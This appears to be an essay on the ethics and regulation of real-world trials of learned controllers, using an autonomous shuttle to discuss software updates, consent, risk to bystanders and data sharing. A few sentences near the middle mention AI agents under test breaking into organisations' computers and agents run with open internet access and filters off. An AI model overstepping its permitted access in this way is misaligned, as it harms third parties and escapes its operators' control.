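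As of early December 2026, the committee had not voted. Grassi's *Le système de conduite assistée de Tesla en Europe devra attendre encore* reports that a meeting due on 1 December was moved to 15 December. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) also says a vote on that date is only possible. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Tesla Mag, a site for Tesla enthusiasts, counts 12 EU countries that already allow the system, with 28.6 per cent of the population, in *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026). Germany, which has said it supports approval, would bring that to 47.1 per cent, and adding France would bring it to 62.4 per cent.

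France's position is unclear. Tesla Mag reports that the government had not publicly stated a position, whereas TechCentral.ie reports that France won't authorise the system as it stands. Jakobi (2026) reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the European Commission wants further safety changes before any EU-wide approval. If the EU rejects the system, the Dutch approval would lapse after six months, according to Denmark's road authority, and the national approvals based on it would also lapse.

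In Europe, an authority tests every update before Tesla releases it and can refuse it, and the same check would suit a trial well. Nobody in the US approves driver assistance software in advance.

### How an update can void earlier evidence

If the shuttle's developers discover the problem at the sunny bend and retrain the controller on 5,000 images with glare, the retraining can change any of the network's internal numbers, including those it uses at noon on a straight road. The new controller may handle the bend but fail somewhere the old one was safe. The 1,000 failure-free hours were recorded with the old version, so they can't be counted as hours for the new one.

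Frequent updates can keep a trial from producing strong evidence. If the operator changes the controller every 100 hours, ten versions cover 1,000 hours, but the latest has only 100. If it has no failures in that time, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 3 per 100 hours, ten times the limit for a single version that ran all 1,000 hours without a failure.

If there is good evidence that the update changed little, hours driven by the old version can raise the authority's confidence in the new one before it drives. The Bayesian method then requires fewer clean hours from the new version.

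Permit rules don't always cover such changes. California DMV's *Modified Regulatory Text Article 3.7 Express Terms* (2026), a January draft, lists the changes that require a driverless test permit to be modified. They include new areas, new hours and a new vehicle model, but not a new version of the driving software as such. A higher top speed counts only if the increase is more than 15 miles an hour (about 24 km/h). Neither raising the shuttle's top speed from 10 to 25 km/h nor completely retraining its controller would in itself require a modification under this list, although the changes might break another condition of its permit.

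#### Freezing the version

The simplest rule is to allow no changes during a trial, so that the evidence clearly applies to one system. The operator has to freeze the monitor, maps, settings and sensor software along with the controller, because changing a threshold in the monitor can matter as much as replacing the controller's neural network.

Freezing the software leaves known faults in place. If the team finds the glare problem after 300 hours, it can keep the bus away from the bend in low sun and finish the trial, or repair the controller and restart the count of hours. Security weaknesses may need to be repaired before the trial ends. Freezing also conflicts with some duties after a trial. California DMV requires manufacturers that deploy vehicles to keep map information up to date, and a vehicle that someone other than the manufacturer owns or leases may not drive itself until it has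 the available, validated updates. The authority should therefore expect to approve some changes eventually, even if it approves none during the first trial.

#### Regression tests

A regression test repeats old tests on the new version to see whether anything has become worse. FiveAI checked updates in simulated scenarios and in replays of real drives before installing them in a car. TRL describes further stages on a test track and then on the road without passengers, with TRL reviewing changes for safety and an insurer reviewing liability. TRL calls itself an independent assessor, but it also developed the safety case and belonged to the project's consortium, so an authority might want another assessor as well.

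The total score can hide new faults. Suppose the old controller failed 40 of 2,000 scenarios and the new one fails 30. The new one may pass 35 of the scenarios that the old one failed, but fail 25 that the old one passed. The operator had evidence of safety in those 25 scenarios and no longer does. The authority should ask for a list of the new failures as well as the totals.

Replays have the same limitation as shadow mode, because the images come from the old controller's path. Scenarios also become less useful as tests once developers train on them. A controller that has learned from 5,000 images of the sunny bend should pass a test there, so the team also needs to test it on bends that were kept out of the training data.

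#### Change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets manufacturers get approval for some future changes in advance. Congress gave it explicit power to do so in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for devices with AI functions two years later. A *predetermined change control plan* has three parts:

1. A description of the planned modifications, specific enough for the FDA to review.
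2. A protocol that states what data the manufacturer will use, how it will retrain the model, which tests the new version must pass and how it will release the update.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol and the device's intended use stays the same. If a new version fails the agreed tests, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

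For the shuttle, a plan might allow retraining on glare images from the route, with no change to the shuttle's speed, area or weather limits. Before driving on the street, the new version would have to pass every earlier track test and detect at least as many people as the old one in every tested lighting condition. Setting the plan in advance avoids a full review of each small repair and prevents the developers from choosing an easier test after seeing how the update performs.

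The plan depends on how well its tests can check each new version. Developers of tumour-detection software can run every version on the same set of scans with known diagnoses and count the tumours it misses. A fixed set of images can't test the shuttle's steering, because each steering command changes the next camera image. An authority could reasonably approve map corrections in advance, and perhaps retraining of a separate detector that it can test on fixed images. If the operator retrains the part that steers, the new version should start again on the closed road, with the dummies, at the speed of the first trial.

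## Operator consent and risk to third parties

When the operator signs the permit application for its shuttle, it accepts the risk of losing the shuttle, the money it has spent and its reputation. The safety driver, the passengers and people in the street could be injured or killed, and the operator cannot accept that risk on their behalf.

*The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks* (Segal and Wendler, 2024) describes consent as waiving a right you hold against someone else. You can waive your right to keep a guest out of your home, but not your neighbour's right to keep that guest out of theirs. The operator can likewise waive only its own claims. A contract between the operator and the town can settle who pays for an injury, but the injured pedestrian never agreed to the risk.

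| Who is exposed | What they can accept | Where their consent runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Damage to the bus, lost money, a failed trial | It covers nobody else |
| Safety driver and other employees | Some personal risk, if they can refuse without losing pay | The employer must still keep the work reasonably safe |
| Passengers | The risk of the ride, if they know about it and have another way to travel | Young children cannot give it, and it ends when the passenger gets off |
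| Third parties | In principle, as much as a passenger | The operator cannot find and ask everyone who might cross the road |

The same person can appear in more than one row, and a woman who agrees to ride the shuttle has not agreed to meet it at a crossing. A passenger's consent also means little if the shuttle has replaced the only bus to the hospital, so the permit could require the ordinary bus to keep running during the trial.

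### Consenting to a risk that nobody knows

According to Segal and Wendler, bioethicists largely agree that valid consent requires a person to be competent, have and understand the relevant information, choose voluntarily and communicate the choice. For a shuttle passenger, the relevant information includes the chance of getting hurt, which nobody knows.

The operator can still be honest about what it doesn't know. After 1,000 hours without a failure, it could truthfully tell passengers that the bus has a perfect record. But to decide whether to ride, they need to know that this record does not rule out a harmful error by the controller about once in 830 trips, and that a safety driver and an emergency brake are there to catch such errors. They should also hear which conditions the bus has never driven in, what the worst foreseeable injury is and how to get off.

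Medical researchers have faced a similar problem. In 2016, two US government research institutes received a proposal to infect healthy volunteers with the Zika virus to study a vaccine. Zika can cause severe brain damage in a fetus. In *Ethical Considerations for Zika Virus Human Challenge Trials*, Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues (2017) found that the known risks to adult volunteers were similar to those in early drug trials. The main one was a nerve disease called Guillain-Barré syndrome, which they estimated at about 1 to 2 cases per 10,000 infections. But nobody knew all the effects the virus could have or how long they might last.

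The committee did not conclude that this uncertainty made consent impossible, but it held that the trial would need a high social benefit to justify the risks. It suggested dealing with unforeseen complications through close and prolonged monitoring, prompt treatment and compensation for injury. Someone who consents to an unknown risk therefore relies heavily on what the researchers will do if something goes wrong, and the shuttle's passengers would need to know that too.

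Consent can also go out of date. If the team discovers the glare problem at the sunny bend, passengers who signed up earlier agreed to ride a bus that seemed safer than it was, and the operator should ask them again. A new signature alone is not enough, because many research participants do not fully understand the risks they accept, according to surveys cited in the University of Washington's *Clinical trials' ethical liability*. Asking each passenger two or three questions about the bus would be a better check of their understanding.

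### Limits for people who do consent

Most countries' research rules set no maximum risk for consenting adults, but most review committees refuse some studies as too dangerous. Segal and Wendler think the committees are right. They imagine a study that enrols ten competent adults, exposes each to a 50 per cent risk of death, and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of slightly improving the treatment of a common illness. If enough people had the illness, the expected benefits could outweigh the deaths, but the study would still be wrong.

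A common explanation is that such studies would damage public trust in research. Segal and Wendler find this inadequate, because it suggests that the study might be acceptable if nobody heard about it. They argue instead that consent itself has limits, and they offer two principles to explain them:

- Under the *Interest Principle*, consent cannot make an act permissible if people are better off without the power to permit acts of that kind. People make mistakes, and a power to let others play Russian roulette with us would do far more harm than good.
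- Under the *Respect Principle*, consent cannot make an act permissible if it would be disrespectful to treat someone as able to permit it.

Both principles allow serious risks, because people also have a strong interest in making sacrifices for others. About 3 to 6 in 10,000 living kidney donors die from the donation. Segal and Wendler use that figure to defend research biopsies of the kidney, whose estimated risk of death ranges from about 1 in 8,000 to 3 in 1,000.

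The authority could compare the shuttle with kidney donation by starting from the 3 harmful errors per 1,000 hours that the record cannot rule out. If containment fails for one error in ten, and one in a hundred of those failures kills a given passenger, a 24-minute ride carries a risk of death of about 1.2 in a million. After a year of riding once every working day, or about 250 rides, a passenger's total risk would reach the lower figure for kidney donors. An adult could probably consent to that, but it is a lot to accept for a bus ride. Segal and Wendler also require that a study's benefits to others justify its risks, so the passenger's consent alone would not make the trial acceptable.

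Libertarians object that competent adults should decide for themselves what happens to their bodies. The two principles also give no precise limit. Segal and Wendler accept this and leave the figure to the judgement of reasonable, informed people.

One method first sets the risk that is acceptable without consent, then determines how much additional risk consent can justify. For people who cannot consent, such as young children, international guidelines allow only minimal risk or slightly more in research that offers them no benefit. A pedestrian who could consent but was never asked does not clearly belong with either the people who consent or those who cannot.

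### How much risk a bystander may bear

Research ethicists call third parties *bystanders*. Steel (2026), in *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?*, notes that US research rules set no specific limit on risks to bystanders and do not require their consent. Review boards may not consider bystanders at all. *Acceptance of Mobile Health in Communities Underrepresented in Biomedical Research* gives the example of people whom a participant's sensors happen to record. They do not meet the definition of a human subject, so a board may overlook their rights. It is hard to justify giving volunteers more protection than bystanders.

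#### The near-zero standard

Shah and colleagues, the ethics committee for a proposed trial that would infect volunteers with Zika, wanted especially strong protection for third parties. A volunteer could pass the virus to a sexual partner, or a mosquito could carry it to someone else. These people would usually not have consented and might not know that they had been exposed. Some, such as children, could not consent even if asked. The committee also expected involuntary risks to provoke a stronger public backlash. *NIH ethics panel vetoes Zika human infection trials* reports that the committee considered risks to third parties reasonable only if researchers could reduce them to "near-zero". Since nobody knew exactly how Zika spread or for how long, the committee decided that the trial should not go ahead at that time.

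Whether the shuttle meets this standard depends on whether "near zero" refers to each person's risk or to the chance that anyone is hurt. The first risk budget gave 0.0025 expected injuries for the whole trial. If 5,000 people use the streets on the route, the average person's risk is 1 in 2 million, which most people would call near zero. The chance that somebody gets hurt is 1 in 400, which is harder to call near zero. If the controller makes a harmful error on every trip, that chance rises to about 1 in 16.

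For Zika, researchers could have reduced the risk by keeping volunteers in hospital until they no longer tested positive. The equivalent for the shuttle is to test it on a fenced road with dummies, where the operator would learn little about how it behaves around real pedestrians. A strict near-zero standard would therefore allow a street trial only if containment alone were enough to meet it.

Pedestrians can also protect themselves better than the bystanders in the Zika trial could, because they can see the bus and keep away from it. The committee's reasoning applies fully to the organisations that AI agents broke into, which had no such warning.

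#### Whether the trial uses people

Frowe (2019), in *Bystanders, risks, and consent*, rejects a fixed, very low threshold for risk. She argues that the permissible risk depends on what the trial could achieve, and that researchers may sometimes expose a person without consent to a significant risk of serious harm for the sake of others. Participants normally have to consent because a trial risks harming them by using them, whereas harm to bystanders is a side effect, which is easier to justify. Walen (2020), in *Using, risking, and consent*, draws the same distinction.

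On Frowe's view, a shuttle that would give an isolated district its first bus service could justify more risk to pedestrians than one that would save the operator a driver's wages. The authority would have to check these benefits itself, because the operator has a strong incentive to exaggerate them. It should also count only benefits that would not arise without the trial. The Zika panel doubted the value of its trial partly because field trials of vaccines were already planned, as members explained in an article for The Hastings Center. If another town is already testing the same bus in similar streets, the authority may learn very little from a second trial.

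The distinction between using people and harming them as a side effect is less clear for the shuttle than for a medical trial. A Zika researcher doesn't need the volunteer's neighbours and would prefer them to stay away, but the shuttle's team needs pedestrians in order to learn how the controller behaves around them. That makes pedestrians more like participants than bystanders, at least when the shuttle is reacting to them. Participants in a drug trial have to consent even though the researchers don't need them to suffer side effects. This counts against a reply Frowe could make, that the shuttle's team needs only the pedestrians' presence and gains nothing from hurting them.

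#### Rights that depend on how the danger arises

Hanser (2020), in *Risky research and bystander consent*, thinks that people do not lose strong rights against researchers just because they are bystanders, and that in some cases researchers would have to get bystanders' informed consent. In Hanser's view, whether they must depends partly on how the research endangers people.

Three versions of the shuttle trial show why this matters:

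- The bus runs to its timetable at 10 km/h and meets whoever happens to be there.
- The team schedules extra trips for the end of the school day, because it needs more data on children.
- An engineer steers the bus towards an unsuspecting pedestrian to see whether the controller brakes.

The third version requires the pedestrian's consent, even if the engineer is almost certain that the brakes will work. The first looks much like ordinary traffic. In the second, nobody aims at anyone, but the operator deliberately increases the danger to particular people because they are useful to the test. An authority should therefore ask for a much better reason for the second than for the first, even if the calculated risk is the same.

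The authority will get less help from moral philosophy than it might expect. *Does benefit justify research with children?* points out that ethical theories cover harming people in much more depth than exposing them to a risk of harm. Members of the Zika panel wanted a practical remedy, and *Bystander risk social value and ethics of human research* proposes a new review mechanism to address bystander risk in advance.

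### Whether the law can give a community's permission

If every bystander had a right to refuse, almost no trial could take place. Even if each of the 5,000 people on the shuttle's route were 99.9 per cent likely to agree, the chance that all of them would agree would be below 1 per cent. Steel adds that each would have to be free to withdraw later, as research participants are.

He also argues that such a right could not exist for everyone. Driving to work slightly increases the danger to pedestrians, and staying at home slightly increases the chance that his floor will collapse onto the neighbour below. If both the pedestrian and the neighbour had a veto, he could do neither. Similarly, refusing the shuttle trial would leave people in the cars they drive now, which also hit pedestrians.

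Steel thinks a community as a whole has the right to decide which risks its members may impose on one another, but that it already exercises this right through its laws. On this view, researchers who follow the law in a legitimate democratic state have whatever community permission they need. Meetings and advisory boards can improve a trial, but researchers don't need them to obtain permission. *Government policy experiments and informed consent* similarly argues that some experiments that governments run or authorise do not need participants' individual consent.

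On this view, if the shuttle has a valid permit, the town's residents have already agreed to the trial, including those who voted for the losing side. Steel accepts that democracies often neglect minorities, but he argues that if such failings easily cancelled a state's authority over research, they would also cancel its authority over taxes, traffic and food safety. He also doubts that anyone can find a better-defined community to ask. The people on the shuttle's route have an interest in the trial, but so do commuters from the next town and everyone who might later ride the shuttle.

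*Democracy as Uninformed Non-Consent* rejects the idea that democracy can substitute for consent, partly because voters know too little. This suggests that an authority should tell residents it has permitted the trial on their behalf, rather than that they have consented to it. The permit may still be valid, since a law can bind people who never agreed to it.

#### When no law covers the test

Steel holds that following a legitimate state's general laws is enough unless the state requires more. The absence of a specific rule would then count as permission. This is fairly convincing for a British shuttle trial with a safety driver, because Parliament has passed laws on automated vehicles and could have required someone to examine the controller first.

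Steel's argument is less convincing for tests of AI agents, which have no comparable permit scheme. It relies on people having had a fair say, but voters cannot lobby about tests they have never heard of. The people affected may also live in another country and have had no part in making the laws that the operator followed. Even where no law covers testing, the law still prohibits breaking into computers, so the community at most permitted the operators to run a risk and never permitted the break-ins.

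Steel has a different approach for people whose government cannot speak for them, such as a persecuted minority in an authoritarian state. He compares them to an unconscious patient with no known relatives. Doctors may treat the patient if waiting would do harm and the decision depends little on personal values. By the same reasoning, researchers could test reflective roof coatings that keep homes cooler, since hardly anyone wants to suffer from heat. If researchers are unsure whether a fair democratic process would accept their work, that counts strongly against going ahead.

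He does not apply this approach to new technology in a democracy, but it seems sensible for tests that no legislature has considered. Testing an agent on computers confirmed to be sealed off would pass easily. A test that gave a capable agent open internet access with its filters off would be much harder to defend, because the developers could not confidently predict what the public would say. The approach could delay harmless work if developers treated every conceivable objection as a reason to stop. Steel warns against this because somebody will always object.

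### What San Francisco residents wrote

Many people in San Francisco objected to a driverless taxi service that the state had approved. California's Public Utilities Commission received public comments on whether driverless taxis should be allowed to charge for rides in the city. In *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)*, Nordhoff (2023) analysed 325 of these comments, written between February 2020 and August 2023.

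Several residents complained about consent. They called themselves "guinea pigs" or lab rats, and one described being an unwilling participant in a test on public streets. Another wrote that the people at risk would get no compensation while the companies kept the profits. Others asked who would be responsible after a crash, or demanded that the companies share their incident data.

Many comments were about losing control in everyday situations. Pedestrians and cyclists wrote that they normally make eye contact with a driver before crossing, which they can't do with an empty car. A blind resident worried that a car might hit them and their guide dog. One person feared that a driverless car would "just hit me and keep going". The Cruise collision happened about seven weeks after the last comment.

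Other residents supported the cars. Cyclists who had been hit by human drivers wrote that they felt safer near driverless cars, which stopped at stop signs and gave them plenty of room. These cyclists faced the same risk as the objectors but welcomed the cars, so giving either group a veto would have overruled the other.

The comments do not show how many residents held each view, because people chose whether to write and Nordhoff's automatic count missed some relevant sentences. The count included a sentence under a theme only if it contained at least two listed keywords. It recorded 25 sentences on public engagement but none on transparency, even though the paper quotes several residents who complained about secrecy. It recorded only one sentence about the cars being safer, while the paper quotes eight comments on that subject.

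In Steel's view, the objectors were heard and lost. But many of their complaints, such as those about lost jobs, blocked buses and what the city's streets are for, are left out of a calculation of injury risk. If a shuttle trial raised similar disputes, an elected body would be better placed to settle them than a vehicle safety department.

### Whom the EU AI Act protects

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires informed consent for real-world tests outside a regulatory sandbox, but only from "subjects", defined as natural persons who participate in the test. The developer must tell subjects about the test's purpose, duration and any inconvenience it may cause. Subjects can refuse or withdraw at any time without giving a reason.

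If a company tests a learned controller on a gas network and signs up 300 households, the household members who take part are subjects. A neighbour on the same gas main is not, and neither is someone walking past when a pipe leaks. The Act defines consent as willingness to take part, which fits people who enrol but not people who are merely exposed, so it is hard to read "participates" as covering everyone whose gas the controller regulates.

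The consent rule therefore does not cover third parties, who have to rely on the authority's power to stop the test and on liability law. Under the Act, developers in a regulatory sandbox remain liable for damage to third parties, which helps people after an injury but gives them no say beforehand.

### What an authority can require instead

Since the shuttle's operator cannot ask everyone, the authority can impose conditions that do some of the work of consent. Each has weaknesses.

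A *cap on individual risk* protects people who face much more risk than average. The average person on the route has a 1 in 2 million chance of injury, but a crossing guard who stands at the sunny bend every day might account for 5 per cent of all exposure. The guard's risk would be 1 in 8,000, or 250 times the average. The authority could limit the risk to the most exposed person and have the operator move trips away from the guard's shift. But an operator can also meet the cap by spreading the same danger over more people, so the authority needs to limit the total risk as well. Applying either limit requires an error rate that nobody knows.

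*Notice* gives people a chance to avoid the bus. The operator could paint it a bright colour, put up signs along the route and publish the timetable with a phone number for stopping the trial. But a blind pedestrian can't read the signs, and someone who lives on the route can't avoid it. Notice may also affect the results, since some people will step in front of the bus to test its brakes. An operator testing software agents can't warn every organisation on the internet, but it could mark the agents' traffic with a contact address, though this would make the test somewhat less realistic.

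Consultation can improve the trial even if residents have no veto. Someone who drives the route home every evening may mention that the sun is blinding at one bend, which months of simulation might never reveal. The main objection is that the operator can listen and change nothing. US researchers who test emergency treatments on patients who can't consent have to consult the community, but Steel notes that the regulator requires them only to consider the community's views. He also reports that the evidence on what such engagement achieves is weak.

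Poor consultation can do damage. Steel describes how authorities in Cambodia and Cameroon cancelled two trials of an HIV prevention drug in the early 2000s after public controversy. The Cambodian team held many public meetings, but attendees wanted insurance that would continue after the trial, and the US funder could not commit money for that. The team pursued the question out of public view, so the attendees felt stonewalled. The same kind of drug later proved highly effective. International research guidelines advise settling in advance who has the final say, and the shuttle's authority should announce who that is before the first meeting.

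A *fair choice of location* prevents operators from picking the district least able to complain. Shah and colleagues considered running the Zika trial where the virus was already spreading, because volunteers there would face less additional risk. They found several problems, including a possible new outbreak and poorer access to treatment. An operator could similarly argue for testing the shuttle on a street with many accidents because it would add little to the danger, but residents there already bear more risk than others and have good reason to refuse more. The authority could require that the people exposed be likely to use the service. But the safest first route may be through an industrial estate whose workers would never ride the shuttle, and moving the trial around town to share the burden would take the controller to unfamiliar crossings.

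*Insurance* ensures there is money for an injured person even if the operator goes bankrupt. Insurers usually base prices on past claims, but a new controller has none, so they may charge a very high premium, limit the payout or exclude the controller's errors, which are the main danger. The authority should therefore read the exclusions as well as the certificate. Insurance can also make an operator less careful, unless the insurer checks the bus and charges more for bad practice.

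*Compensation without proof of fault* would spare victims a difficult court case. An injured pedestrian might otherwise have to show that someone was negligent in training a neural network whose behaviour its own developers cannot explain. There is a precedent in Walter Reed's yellow fever experiments in Cuba in the early 1900s, which, according to Shah and colleagues, provided payments to the families of volunteers who died. Pedestrians have a stronger claim to compensation than those volunteers because they did not agree to take part.

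A promise to pay €2 million per injury should cost the operator little if its risk estimate is right. The expected cost would be €5,000 for 0.0025 expected injuries, and €125,000 if the controller made a harmful error on every trip. An operator that refuses to make the promise may have less confidence in its estimate than its application suggests.

Such a scheme would also pay people who caused their own injuries, though the authority could exclude deliberate acts. A more serious objection is that a quick payment might end the search for the cause. New Zealand's national accident scheme pays without proof of fault, but in return injured people generally cannot sue for damages. A trial scheme should preserve the right to sue and should never require injured people to stay silent in order to be paid. Even then, an operator with enough money could treat injuries as a business cost, so trials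 would still need a limit on risk.

### Publishing results and sharing data

The remaining condition is that the operator publishes its results. *Mutual Benefit* (Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues, 2024) goes further and argues that companies should share data from road tests as a partial substitute for consent, though it calls this substitute imperfect. A company can ask passengers for consent before they get in, but it can't ask everyone its cars might encounter.

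Goedicke and colleagues compare road tests with US emergency research, where a patient who arrives unconscious cannot consent to an experimental treatment. US rules allow such research without assuming that everyone agrees to it. A review board examines each study, and the researchers have to consult the community beforehand and publish information about the results afterwards. Goedicke and colleagues think that approval by a public authority can play much of the same role for road tests, but only if the authority has the data to make an informed decision.

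The US rules allow emergency research without consent only if the patient's life is in danger and the treatment could directly benefit them. The shuttle offers no such benefit to a pedestrian crossing the road. A comparison with emergency medicine can therefore support consultation and publication, but it can't justify as much risk as those rules allow for patients.

Goedicke and colleagues also appeal to fairness. The public bears the risk of a test while the company gains most of the knowledge. If the shuttle's operator publishes what happened at the sunny bend, other companies can check their own controllers for the same fault without endangering anyone else. The researchers want companies to share more data as events become more serious:

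| Event | What the company would share | When |
|---|---|---|
| Normal driving | Enough to judge how the vehicle treats other road users, plus useful facts such as road damage | Close to real time |
| A safety driver takes over | Enough for another company to reconstruct the situation | Within one to two weeks |
| Collision | As much as possible | Within one to two weeks |

An independent body would manage access, as the non-profit organisation MITRE does for aviation safety data in the United States.

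Companies are likely to object that the data are trade secrets. Goedicke and colleagues reply that US trade secret law does not prevent governments from requiring disclosure. They give more weight to the argument that mandatory sharing amounts to taking private property, for which the US Constitution requires compensation. The proposal also has a fairness problem, because much of the benefit may go to competing companies instead of the people who crossed in front of the bus.

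Trip records also raise privacy problems, since they could reveal that a passenger visited a domestic violence shelter. Goedicke and colleagues would leave out passengers' identities and the start and end of each trip, and concentrate on failures and near misses. But a recording of a near miss shows the person the bus nearly hit. If the operator shared it without blurring that person's face, strangers could study a video of someone who had agreed to neither the risk nor the sharing.
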